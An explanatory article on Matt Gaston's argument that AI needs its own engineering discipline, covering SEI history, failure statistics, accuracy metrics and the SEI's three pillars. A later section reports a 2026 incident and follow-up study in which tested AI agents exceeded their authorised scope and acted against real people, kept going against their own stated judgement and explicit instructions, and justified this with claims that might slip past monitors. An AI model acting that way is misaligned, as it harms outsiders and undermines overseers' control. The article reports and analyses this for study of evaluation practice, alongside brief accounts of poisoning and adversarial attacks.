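# Matt Gaston's case for AI engineering as a distinct engineering discipline

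## Matt Gaston, the Software Engineering Institute and the meaning of AI engineering

Matt Gaston, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dependable artificial intelligence (AI) needs its own engineering discipline. In *The Beginnings of AI Engineering*, Gaston (2021) says that software and systems engineering remain critical, but that their methods have gaps when applied to systems that learn their behaviour from data, because these systems differ from traditional software.

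Gaston's employer, the university's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), calls the proposed discipline AI engineering, meaning the tools, systems and processes that make AI work dependably in real use. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021) defines it more fully as an emerging field that combines systems engineering, software engineering, computer science and human-centered design so that AI systems serve human needs in a mission. Other groups use the name differently. The consultancy Gartner uses it mainly for operations, in which a company joins up the separate routines it uses to run its data, models and software agents.

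Gaston has made the case mostly in slides, talks and short statements, and named colleagues at the SEI wrote much of the detail.

### Gaston's career

Gaston studied mathematics at the University of Notre Dame and earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, specialising in AI and machine learning. He served in the US Air Force and spent about ten years at the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, where he was technical director of the Advanced Analysis Laboratory. He then became director of research at Viz, a business area of the defence contractor General Dynamics C4 Systems, and led research for its Battle Management System Division.

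He joined the SEI in 2011 and was the founding director of its Emerging Technology Center, which applied new software technologies to the work of the Defense Department and other agencies. Under him, the center's research grew to include advanced computing, applied AI and how people and machines work together. In July 2021 the SEI put him in charge of a new AI Division. He has spent nearly all of his career in or close to national security, and he addresses his argument first to people who must buy and field a system and answer for what it does.

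He still directs the division in 2026. A speaker page from Capital Factory, a Texas technology investor, describes a team that helps the Defense Department develop and use AI that is "reliable, responsible, safe, fair, and transparent". INSA, an association for the US intelligence community, calls Gaston "a founder of the discipline of AI Engineering" in its biography of him. Biographies like these usually come from the speaker or the speaker's employer, so the phrase probably reflects how the SEI sees its role, but it does little to show that the discipline exists.

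### The institute and its earlier campaign

The SEI is a federally funded research and development center, a body that works for the US government without being part of it. The Defense Department sponsors it and Carnegie Mellon runs it. The department set it up in 1984 to bring engineering discipline to how people write and buy software.

The problem behind that decision was already old. By the late 1960s, large programs so often arrived late, over budget and short of their specifications that people spoke of a software crisis. *Software's Chronic Crisis* (Gibbs, 1994) recounts that a NATO committee brought together some fifty programmers, computer scientists and industrialists in the autumn of 1968 to look for a solution. They didn't find one, but they named the goal "software engineering", and the name stuck.

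The SEI is best known for the Capability Maturity Model, a 1991 scale for grading how well an organisation controls its software work. Assessors used interviews and questionnaires to place a programming team on one of five levels, from chaos at level 1 to exemplary management at level 5. The model was based on the idea that a team that measures its own process can predict its results and then improve them.

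Gibbs described one division of the defence contractor Raytheon that failed the assessment. From 1988 it spent $1 million a year on inspection and testing guidelines and on training its 400 programmers to follow them. Within three years it had climbed two levels. By mid-1994 its productivity had more than doubled, most of its projects were finishing early and under budget, and each dollar spent had saved $7.80 in avoided rework. This is one division compared only with its own past, so some of the gain may have had other causes. Still, an engineering discipline ought to be able to show results of this kind.

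When the AI Division opened, SEI director Paul Nielsen said the Defense Department had founded the institute to bring engineering discipline to software, and that the new division had a similar goal for AI. It was meant to turn AI from "one-time, custom-crafted solutions" into programs and services that others can repeat and rely on, he said. The SEI has also extended its earlier work on maturity models to AI. In June 2026 Carnegie Mellon University announced an AI Adoption Maturity Model, which the SEI had produced with the consultancy Accenture.

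The parallel with software is less comforting than it sounds, because it is unclear whether software development ever became an engineering discipline. When Gibbs wrote, ten years after the SEI opened, about 75 per cent of the 261 organisations that assessors had graded were still at level 1, and Gibbs called software engineering "a term of aspiration". Seventeen years later, the computer scientist David Parnas argued in *Software Engineering—Missing in Action* that researchers and practitioners had written a great deal about software development but had failed to create a new engineering discipline. A sceptic could conclude that AI engineering will also remain a slogan for decades. But the Raytheon case suggests that better methods can pay for themselves long before a field becomes an engineering discipline.

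### Models, systems and data science

Most modern AI systems are based on machine learning, in which a programmer fits a model to data instead of writing every rule by hand. Suppose a repair depot wants to know which of its pumps will fail within a month. It has a thousand old records, each giving a pump's vibration in millimetres per second and whether the pump then failed. A traditional programmer might ask an experienced mechanic and write a rule that flags any pump with a reading above 7.

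In machine learning the programmer chooses a general formula with some numbers left open, for instance

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bv)}}$$

where *v* is the vibration reading and *p* is the estimated chance of failure. A computer then searches for the values of *a* and *b* that best match most of the records. Say it settles on *a* = −6 and *b* = 1. A pump that reads 4 now gets a 12 per cent chance of failing, and a pump that reads 8 gets 88 per cent. The programmer checks these estimates against records kept out of the search, since a formula can match the data it grew from and do badly on anything new. The formula and its two fitted numbers are the model. Large modern models have billions of such numbers and far more elaborate formulas, but people still fit them to examples and test them on others.

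The AI system is everything that has to work for the model to be useful: the sensors, the code that carries readings to the model, the computer it runs on, the screen that shows the result and the mechanic who decides whether to pull the pump. If the depot buys new sensors that report in inches per second, a pump shaking at 8 millimetres per second produces a reading of 0.31, and the model puts the pump's chance of failure at about 0.3 per cent. The system has broken, even though the model is unchanged and would still score well on the old records.

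Data science covers the first half of this story, in which a data scientist finds that vibration predicts failure, picks a formula, fits it and measures how good it is. The engineer's problems start at about that point. Someone has to notice the new sensors, keep an earlier version of the model to fall back on, and pay for upkeep in year ten.

Three of Gaston's SEI colleagues, Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya, made this point to Defense Department decision makers in *AI Engineering* (2019). They wrote that ready-made machine-learning software can make AI look easy to implement, but that a system people can trust in the field and keep extending for decades takes serious planning and steady resources. They wanted data scientists to work inside software engineering teams, alongside specialists in the problem, rather than in a separate shop that hands over a finished model. Industry was finding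 much the same. In *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), Amershi, Begel and colleagues observed Microsoft's software teams building AI applications and described their work as a nine-stage workflow. They reported that the push to put AI into products had forced organisations to change how they develop software.

Horneman and colleagues also insisted that an AI system is a software-intensive system, so the established principles of good software apply to it. At least on paper, then, the SEI's position was that AI engineering builds on software engineering rather than starting afresh. To be a separate discipline, it would have to add something to software engineering, and how much it adds is harder to establish.

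### What makes a field an engineering discipline

Engineers have long argued over what "engineering" means. *Academic Legitimacy of the Software Engineering Discipline* (Berry, 1992) reports a definition, developed by Mary Shaw, Watts Humphrey and others, of engineering as the systematic use of scientific knowledge to build cost-effective solutions to practical problems. The professional body IEEE instead asks for a "systematic, disciplined, quantifiable approach". Neither definition gives an outsider a way to recognise when a field has become an engineering discipline.

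Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, examined how older branches of engineering had matured. *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software* (Shaw, 1990) concluded that software engineering was not yet a true engineering discipline but could become one. Engineering fields start as crafts, in which talented people work by intuition and cannot easily teach others how they do it. As demand grows, a commercial stage follows, in which trained workers use established procedures and gradually refine them. *Art, Science, and Engineering* (McConnell, 2001) explained that production then runs into problems that trial and error cannot solve, and if enough money is at stake, a science develops around them. Professional engineering appears once that science is good enough to guide everyday practice.

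Bridges show how slow this can be. Shaw's later lecture slides, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, start with the Romans, who improved their bridges by watching them fail and repairing them, and did not use mathematics to decide size or shape. Builders in the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution had rules of thumb about proportions and, eventually, iron. Good theories of forces and of the strength of materials existed by about 1700, and tables of material properties by about 1750. Formal analysis of a whole bridge came only around 1850, after the Dee Bridge collapsed in 1847. Today Pennsylvania's transport department requires designers of simple bridges to use its software, which produces the design automatically. Shaw writes that engineering "enables ordinary people to do things that formerly required virtuosos".

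The 1990 paper also listed five steps for software: understand what expertise consists of, recognise the different ways of getting information, encourage routine practice, expect specialisation, and tie science more closely to commercial work. Routine practice is perhaps the least obvious. McConnell noted that in a mature field, most design solves familiar problems by reusing large parts of earlier solutions, and only unusual jobs call for invention. Nielsen's complaint about custom-crafted AI describes a field that has not reached this point.

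Berry's report credits an SEI colleague, Robert Veltre, with the observation that scientific research leaves large gaps that engineers fill through experiment, design practice, production and direct trial. AI engineering could therefore qualify as an engineering discipline even though nobody fully understands why large models behave as they do.

Shaw, Berry and McConnell between them supply five tests that an outsider can apply to AI engineering, or to any other candidate:

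1. There is a body of knowledge that people have tested and written down, so that a newcomer can look up what works and under what conditions.
2. Practitioners share methods, and two competent teams with the same problem would go about it in recognisably similar ways.
3. Schools and employers teach both the theory and the practice.
4. Standards fix common terms and a minimum of acceptable work.
5. Evidence shows that teams who use the methods get better results than teams who do not.

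Software engineering itself has an uneven record on these tests. In slides, Shaw rates standards in software design as "relatively weak" and guidance on trade-offs as largely missing, although shared design patterns and textbooks have spread widely. The fifth test matters most, since a field can acquire courses and standards for methods that don't work. Berry insisted that nobody may legitimately claim that a tool or technique works without having done something to demonstrate it.

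### From a workshop to a division

The organised effort behind AI engineering began in 2019 with a workshop on AI engineering for defence and national security. According to Gaston's slides, the workshop was the basis for the SEI's three pillars: human-centered AI, scalable AI, and robust and secure AI.

In October 2020, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, agreed to fund and guide a national AI engineering initiative led by the SEI. In a statement published by AIwire as *Carnegie Mellon’s Software Engineering Institute to Lead National AI Engineering Initiative* (2020), the SEI complained that organisations often deployed AI in a hurry and that others then found the results hard to replicate or verify. The initiative would draw up a multi-year research and development plan and create tools, practices and processes. The SEI did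 not say how much money was involved. It presented the initiative as a response to growing calls for an AI engineering discipline and cited recommendations from defence advisory bodies. "We are leading a movement to advance this discipline," said Gaston, who was still running the Emerging Technology Center at the time.

The AI Division opened the following July and took over the center's work on AI engineering. Its founders acknowledged that the discipline was still developing. The Software Engineering Institute's *AI Engineering*, the notice for a webcast that September with Gaston and his colleague Rachel Dzombak, used the word "nascent", and two months later Gaston gave his slides a title about beginnings. Shaw's slides cite an older estimate that a software technology takes 15 to 20 years to go from basic research to popular use. At that pace, counting from the 2019 workshop, AI engineering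 would reach popular use between 2034 and 2039.

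## The argument that AI systems need engineering methods of their own

The main source for Gaston's argument is the set of slides for his November 2021 talk, "The Beginnings of AI Engineering". The slides consist of short phrases, quotations and pictures, and nothing in them is labelled as a premise or a conclusion. The following version is therefore a reconstruction:

1. Many modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and learned behaviour differs in kind from behaviour that a programmer writes down.
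2. AI systems often fail in use.
3. Accuracy alone cannot show that a system is fit for use.
4. Existing software and systems engineering is necessary for reliable AI but leaves gaps.
5. Therefore AI needs engineering methods of its own.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4, because if existing methods left no gaps, AI systems could differ from other software and fail often without needing new methods.

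Dzombak had shown the same comparison of software with machine learning and the same slide on AI incidents a month earlier, so those parts of Gaston's argument are probably the SEI's shared position.

### Learned and written behaviour

Gaston compares traditional software with machine learning on four points:

| Traditional software | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Analytical | Empirical |
| Explicit instructions from a programmer | Behaviour learned from data or experience |
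| Reducible and decomposable | Opaque |
| Deterministic | Unpredictable |

An engineer can often work out what a hand-written program will do by reading it. Anyone at the repair depot can read the rule that flags pumps above 7 and question whether 7 is the right threshold. But a large model that recognises pedestrians has millions of fitted numbers, and an engineer who wants to know why it missed a pedestrian has no obvious place to look.

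Engineers usually divide a program into parts with limited connections between them, so that they can test each part alone and trace an error to a single part. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, point out that machine-learning systems lack this structure, which makes the causes of errors hard to locate. A short patch to the code also can't make such a system free of errors.

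The last row of the table is weaker, because a system can be both deterministic and unpredictable. The depot's model is deterministic, since the same reading always gives the same estimate. Even a very large model will give essentially the same answer to the same input if nobody retrains it and its developers switch off the randomness used to pick words in chatbots. But people cannot foresee how it will treat an input unlike any they have tested.

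Traditional software can also surprise people when programs interact, even if every rule they follow was written by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes.

The contrast between written programs and learned models would be better drawn in terms of repair. When a written program misbehaves, an engineer can usually find the lines responsible, change them and make a decent guess at what else the change will affect. People typically repair a learned model by adding examples and retraining it, which may change its answers on inputs that nobody had in mind. Patches to large old programs also have side effects, so although the difference is large, calling it a difference "in kind" may be too strong.

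### How often AI fails

One of Gaston's slides reads "It is hard to get AI right," and the next shows 74 incidents from a public database. He credits the material to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, and to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The classification has three types of failure. In a specification failure, the system does not do what its designer or operator really wanted, as when a pump model learns to avoid false alarms and so misses the most expensive breakdowns. In a robustness failure, a change in surroundings or inputs makes the system unsafe, and the depot's new sensors would be a small example. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

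These incidents show that each sort of failure happens, but not how often, because calculating a failure rate requires the total number of systems. Seventy-four failures among 1,000 systems would be alarming, but among ten million they would be fewer than one in 100,000. The database also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

When the SEI (2021) advertised a webcast in April 2021, it also used a percentage, writing that according to recent estimates around 85 per cent of AI projects fail to get from concept to implementation. It named no source, and the figure does not appear in Gaston's slides. When the SEI advertised Gaston and Dzombak's session that September, it asked why "most AI deployments fail" without giving a percentage.

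The 85 per cent figure most likely began as a forecast. In February 2018 Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2022, 85 per cent of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams in charge. This is different from predicting that projects would never reach implementation, because a project has to deliver something before its outcome can be erroneous. There was also little to measure at the time, since only 4 per cent of the chief information officers Gartner surveyed had implemented AI.

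The following year the technology company Pactera (2019) announced that 85 per cent of AI projects fail to deliver what they promise the business. Pactera sells help with AI projects, its white paper was about translation and localisation, and it did not explain in the announcement how it got the figure. DeNisco Rayome (2019) repeated the figure the same day in *Why 85% of AI projects fail*, on the technology site TechRepublic.

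Neither statement is about projects that never reach implementation. The nearest match is a figure from the news site VentureBeat, cited in *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* (2022), that 87 per cent of data science projects never make it into production. The SEI may have combined the number from one estimate with the outcome from another. Packt's book *Avoiding AI failure* acknowledges that the original source is hard to establish, but both it and the blog post *Why do AI Projects Fail?* (2025) point to a misreading of the 2018 forecast.

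Actual surveys from the period could give very different results. In October 2018 Gartner (2018) reported that about 70 per cent of 307 digital commerce organisations using or piloting AI called their projects very or extremely successful. That figure is probably too high, because the sample excluded firms that had given up on AI.

Better numbers now exist, although most still come from managers judging their own projects. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 leaders of IT infrastructure and operations in late 2025 and found that 28 per cent of AI uses fully succeeded and met expectations for financial return, while 20 per cent failed outright. Gartner (2025) had earlier surveyed 432 organisations about how long projects last. Hill (2025), in *Gartner*, reports that 45 per cent of leaders in organisations with high AI maturity kept projects in production for at least three years, compared with 20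 per cent where maturity was low.

The claim that "most AI projects fail" is true on the 2025 data only if failing means falling short of full success, rather than failing outright. These surveys also don't compare AI projects with ordinary software projects, which have long had disappointing results too.

The reasons for failure complicate Gaston's argument. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) reports that RAND, an American research institute, interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers, and that 84 per cent of those from industry blamed leadership first. Only one of the five root causes RAND identified was a limit of the technology. In *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), practitioners gave 139 answers about the most critical problem behind failed projects, and requirements and data stood out. Gartner's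 infrastructure leaders often said they had expected too much too fast.

A good engineer would catch many of these problems by asking early what the system is for and whether the data exist. That is a reason to do more ordinary engineering, but it is little evidence on whether AI needs new methods. Gartner has some evidence on methods. It found that organisations that made little use of AI engineering had on average 16 per cent fewer models in active use than heavy users. But Gartner means its own version of AI engineering, and firms that are good at AI may use more AI engineering and run more models without one causing the other.

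Headline failure rates are still popular. OpenChain's *AI Systems Engineering* (2026) opens its case for a new discipline by stating that 95 per cent of generative AI projects are expected to fail.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Gaston's argument about accuracy is more solid. It uses image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture, here a street scene, as road, pedestrian, car and so on. He credits the example to Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, and names two ways to score the result. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that the model labels correctly. Intersection over union (IoU) looks at one kind of object at a time:

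$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both the predicted and the true region}}{\text{pixels in either region}}$$

In an invented image of 10,000 pixels, a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the road covers the rest. A model that labels everything as road gets 9,900 pixels right, so its pixel accuracy is 99 per cent. It labels no pixels as pedestrian, so its IoU for the pedestrian is 0/100, or zero.

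Suppose a second model finds 80 of the pedestrian's pixels but also labels 120 pixels of road as pedestrian. It makes 140 mistakes, so its accuracy drops to 98.6 per cent, and its IoU for the pedestrian is 80/220, or about 36 per cent. The first model has the higher accuracy, but a car relying on it would hit the pedestrian.

Machine-learning researchers know this perfectly well, which is why they use IoU. One could say that the example only shows the need to choose a sensible measure. But no single measure covers everything a buyer cares about. A good IoU on daytime photographs tells nobody how the model copes with fog, or whether it will run on the computer in the vehicle. Gaston lists the qualities that an engineer has to trade against one another:

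- accuracy at the task
- the business or mission case
- robustness
- the computing cost of training the model
- the computing cost of running it
- the cost, size, weight and power of the device that carries it
- risk, threats and resilience
- how well people can interpret or explain its results

The list ends in an ellipsis, so he evidently did not think it complete. Some of these qualities can conflict. A larger model may label images better but need more electricity than a small drone can supply. A simpler model may be easier to explain but miss more pedestrians.

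Gaston also shows a diagram of how companies move models into production, taken from *Continuous Delivery for Machine Learning* on the programmer Martin Fowler's website. Over several slides, he asks where test and evaluation belong in the diagram. It is a fair question for a defence buyer, who has to decide whether to accept a system somebody else built.

The slides do not give a method for making these trade-offs, such as deciding how much accuracy a team should give up for a model that an operator can understand. Engineers in older fields have tables and worked cases for decisions like this, and Shaw found that software design largely lacked such guidance too. Premise 3 therefore looks true, and it describes a need that AI engineering would still have to meet.

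### What existing engineering leaves out

For premise 4, Gaston relies on a quotation from Hendrycks and colleagues of UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, who wrote that people "cannot rely exclusively on previous hardware and software engineering practices" to make machine learning safe. Part of their argument is that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to the new problems of software, so nobody should expect software methods to carry over to machine learning.

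The word "exclusively" makes this a modest claim, and few software engineers would object to it. The paper also calls for research on open problems in robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue what people value) and the wider hazards of how people handle these systems. It urges machine-learning researchers to work on safety early, before unsafe design choices become hard to undo. Someone could agree with all of this and still see no need for a new branch of engineering.

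The SEI itself had been more cautious in 2019. Horneman and colleagues, who regarded an AI system as a software-intensive system, wrote that AI exaggerates some concerns that software engineers already have. They named four:

- Designers have to allow for uncertainty in the components, data, models and output.
- Parts of the system change at different speeds, and the data and models may change very often while the rest stays as it is.
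- Managing data takes more resources, both at the start and for as long as the system is in use.
- People who verify, validate and secure the system have to deal with ambiguity and with more openings for attack.

Each of these has a familiar counterpart. Engineers have long built systems around noisy sensors, components that suppliers update on their own schedules, databases that need constant care and code that attackers try to break into. The claim that AI exaggerates these concerns describes a difference of degree, and on that view AI engineering would be a specialism within software engineering, like database or security work. Shaw expected such specialisation as the software field matured.

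If there is a difference in kind anywhere in Gaston's argument, it is probably behind the fourth concern. Verifying a program means checking it against a statement of what it should do. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a pedestrian, which is largely why engineers use machine learning for the task, so examples have to stand in for the specification. A tester can show that the model does well on further examples, but this is weaker than showing that it does what a specification requires. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar complaint about testing on specific cases. However, software teams can't fully specify "easy to use" either, and they get by with watching people try the product.

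Supporters of a separate discipline tend to accept that much of software engineering still applies. Alan Brown, writing for BCS, the British professional body for computing, argues for a separate discipline because AI systems are probabilistic, depend on data and keep evolving, but accepts that rigorous testing, modular architecture, version control and documentation are "not replaced but adapted".

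More recent evidence supports the claim that there are gaps. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced AI systems, reports in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing those systems. The institute wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards. Either a new discipline or a specialism could supply that best practice.

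Gaston's premises give decent support to the claim that AI needs some methods of its own. They do not settle whether those methods belong in a separate discipline, which would need its own tested knowledge, training and standards.

### A test case from 2026

In July 2026 UK AISI was testing AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task over many steps, on a cybersecurity challenge. Staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in 10 of the runs an agent went beyond what the testers had authorised and took action directed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI was not writing about Gaston's argument, but this reference uses the incident to test it.

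Consider first how easily a tester could have missed the problem. Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 per cent. As a simplified illustration, suppose that every run carried this risk independently. The chance that ten runs would show nothing is then

$$\left(\frac{112}{122}\right)^{10} \approx 0.43$$

so a team that stopped after ten runs would have seen a clean record about 43 per cent of the time. It would need about 35 runs to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.

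In fact the risk differed widely between models. Of the ten runs, nine were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and one was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none. At these rates, ten runs of Mythos 5 would all have been clean only about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

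Ordinary engineering could have prevented much of this. UK AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the models' full capabilities. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had no monitoring designed for watching the test live. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended scope, and nobody had explicitly told the agents to stay within that scope.

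The remedies would be just as familiar to a security engineer who worked before machine learning. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests, and was ready to resume most of its tests.

Something similar happened in tests that an outside partner built for Anthropic. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet, and four incidents followed. Anthropic then had a model review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and it found no other case as serious. Unlike Gaston's 74, these four incidents can be compared with a total, the 9.2 million transcripts, although the number of cybersecurity tests would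 be a fairer comparison and is surely much smaller.

But configuration does not explain everything. Nobody told the agents in AISI's tests to deceive anyone, and in some runs an agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this by replaying the most serious run in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during a long task, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person it was targeting was real and had no part in the test.

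After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when the researchers asked it directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it still continued in every run they sampled. When they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested often acted against their own stated judgement in this way. The exception, a newer Anthropic model, may have behaved better partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test.

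The incident is a more serious example of Gaston's point about accuracy. A team that examined Mythos 5 by asking it questions would have recorded the right answers but drawn the wrong conclusion about what it would do. Under the classification on Gaston's slide, the incident was partly a specification failure, because the agents did not behave as the testers wanted, and partly an assurance failure, because nobody was watching the test closely enough to stop it. Better monitoring may not fully solve that problem. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often justified its conduct with bad arguments that its target was simulated, and they warn that such reasoning can make misbehaviour harder for monitors to catch.

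The incident most strongly supports the less often quoted half of premise 4, that existing engineering is necessary. If AISI had blocked internet access, no agent could have reached an outsider, whatever it had learned. That remedy is less suitable outside a laboratory. An agent that orders spare parts for the depot has to deal with real suppliers, and its owner needs some basis for predicting how it will treat them. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the training meant to keep Mythos 5 within bounds carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but say that finding out would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained it. For now, an engineer who wanted to check for this problem before deploying a model would have to conduct research.

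## The three pillars and the eleven recommended practices

The SEI described the content of AI engineering in two ways. It grouped the problems that researchers still have to solve under three pillars, which came out of the 2019 workshop, and it recommended eleven practices that managers can act on right away.

Human-centered AI aims to work with people and for them. Robust and secure AI should operate reliably when it meets uncertainty or threats, and scalable AI should cope with the size, speed and complexity of a mission. At the end of June 2021 the SEI published a white paper on each pillar. Edwards (2021), in *Carnegie Mellon’s SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering*, gives the focus areas:

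| Pillar | Focus areas |
|---|---|
| Human-centered AI | Understanding the context of use and sensing changes over time; human-machine teaming; critical oversight |
| Robust and secure AI | Making components and systems more robust; designing for security challenges; testing, evaluating and analysing systems |
| Scalable AI | Managing data and models at scale; developing and deploying AI across an enterprise; scalable algorithms and infrastructure |

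These papers are research agendas rather than standards, so nobody can certify a system against them. Dzombak, who led the SEI's work on AI engineering, said the papers "state the open questions we see in the field" and identify where work is needed.

Gaston presented the pillars alongside the three types of failure from the incident database and the four research problems listed by Hendrycks and colleagues. Scalability doesn't clearly correspond to anything in either list, because both are about safety, while scalability is largely about whether an organisation can build and run AI at all. The pillars therefore cover more than the incidents Gaston used to motivate them.

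### Human-centered AI

A drone might photograph roads, a model pick out military trucks, and an analyst decide which of them to mark on a shared map. Whether this system helps anyone depends on its context of use. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) includes in that context the users and their tasks, how people and machines split the work, the situations that can arise and the wider organisation. It recommends field observation and interviews as the best way to learn about these. Someone who watched the analyst for an hour might find that each image gets ten seconds of attention, which they could not learn from testing the model.

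The context can also change after the system is in use. In *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*, SEI researcher Carol Smith (2022) borrows the white paper's question of how people and AI systems learn that the context has shifted. If the enemy starts moving supplies in civilian vans, the model will still find trucks as well as before, but the map will no longer show where the supplies are.

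Human-machine teaming means designing for how people and machines depend on each other. Much of it is about trust. An analyst who trusts the model too much will pass on its mistakes, and one who trusts it too little will check every image by hand and gain nothing from it. Smith wants trust to match what the system can do, and recommends telling users plainly about its limits. She also borrows a rule from safety engineering that it should be easy to reach a safe state and hard to reach a dangerous one. Removing a doubtful truck from the map might take one click, while sending its position to people who plan air strikes might need a second person's approval.

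The third focus area, critical oversight, covers the means and habits people use to question and correct a system. *Human-Centered AI* (Van Deusen and Dzombak, 2021) advises that people should be able to appeal, override and reverse an AI system's significant decisions. With the truck detector, an override lets the analyst reject a detection before anyone acts on it. An appeal lets another unit ask a person to recheck a truck already on the map. Reversal is harder because the team has to remove the mark from every copy of the map that other units have made.

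Nobody can reverse an air strike, so following the advice means limiting what a system may decide alone. Smith explicitly reserves for people the final decisions that affect someone's life, health or reputation.

Van Deusen and Dzombak acknowledged that teams still needed guidelines on how much oversight a system requires. The problem has become more pressing now that companies sell AI agents to the public. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that builders must design the mechanisms that make oversight possible, and that putting a person in the loop is not enough by itself. For example, an analyst who has ten seconds per image can make little use of an override button.

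### Robust and secure AI

A detector usually attaches a confidence to each prediction, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of predictions that are right. If the truck detector makes 100 predictions at 90 per cent confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

A common way to summarise calibration is to put predictions with similar confidence into groups and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

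$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of predictions in a group and *N* is the total. If the detector also makes 300 predictions at 60 per cent confidence and gets 180 right, that group has no gap. The overall error is then only 5 points (100/400 × 20), but all of it comes from the confident predictions, which are the ones people are most likely to act on.

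*Knowing When You Don't Know* (Heim, 2022) describes how a system could use a detector's confidence. If a robot's detector is at least 50 per cent confident that it has found a friendly truck, the system marks one on the map. Otherwise, it marks an unknown vehicle or moves the robot for a better look. The rule depends on calibration. A commander who set the threshold at 90 per cent would expect about 10 mistakes in 100 marks but would get 30 with the overconfident detector.

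Heim, an SEI scientist, also pointed out that most standard detectors give a confidence score for what an object is but none for where it is. His team added an estimate of uncertainty about position. In preliminary results, higher uncertainty seemed to go with errors of both kinds, and it rose when one object hid another.

Good calibration on familiar images is no guarantee on unfamiliar ones. The Software Engineering Institute's *Out of Distribution Detection*, a 2025 blog post by Heim and Cole Frank, considers a surveillance system that learned to identify vehicles in the desert and then misidentifies civilian vehicles as military ones in snowy mountains. The post describes three ways to catch such inputs:

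- A team can model what normal data look like and flag anything improbable. This works well on simple tables of numbers but is harder with images, and someone has to decide how unusual is too unusual.
- It can train a model that is able to answer "I don't know", or use several models together and treat disagreement among them as a warning.
- It can add a check to a model it already has, in the simplest case by flagging every prediction with low confidence.

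The last takes the fewest resources, but it misses confident mistakes, which modern models often make on unfamiliar inputs. Heim and Frank think no method is likely to catch every unreliable prediction, and they call detection "a last line of defense" behind testing and monitoring.

Their post explains methods without testing them, but good evidence from elsewhere shows that the problem is separate from accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports a trial of 21 detection methods on 56 models with the same architecture but different training. A model's accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well the methods spotted unfamiliar ones. A buyer who picked the most accurate truck detector therefore could not assume it would be the best at noticing snow. This is stronger support for Gaston's point about accuracy than the street scene on his slides.

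For security, the SEI distinguishes attacks that make a model learn, do or reveal the wrong thing. An attacker makes a model learn the wrong thing by tampering with its training data. For example, if someone adds pictures of trucks with a white square on the roof to a truck detector's training data and labels them as buses, the detector may miss any truck with a white square.

An attacker can make a model do the wrong thing by altering its input, without changing its training. The Software Engineering Institute's *The Challenge of Adversarial Machine Learning* gives the example of stickers on a stop sign that make a car treat it as a 45-mph speed limit sign. A model reveals the wrong thing when an attacker uses its answers to work out what was in its training data, such as which bases the air force had photographed.

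Defences against these attacks can conflict with each other. Brookings' *How to Improve Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* explains that a model made more resistant to poisoned data and altered inputs often reveals more about individual training examples. A team with secret training images might reasonably accept a detector that is somewhat easier to fool.

### Scalable AI

Managing data and models soon becomes difficult. If the air force keeps a separate truck detector for each of ten regions and retrains them monthly, it will have 120 new versions after a year, each with its own training images, and somebody has to know which version is on which drone. In enterprise development, the ten regional teams share ways of labelling images, testing models and sending out updates instead of each inventing their own.

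Algorithms and infrastructure have to scale down as well as up, because a team may train its model in a data centre and then have to run it on a device with a tiny battery. Gaston illustrated this range with two images. One was a 2018 OpenAI chart showing that the computing used for the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. The other was the Black Hornet Nano, a drone small enough to hold in one hand.

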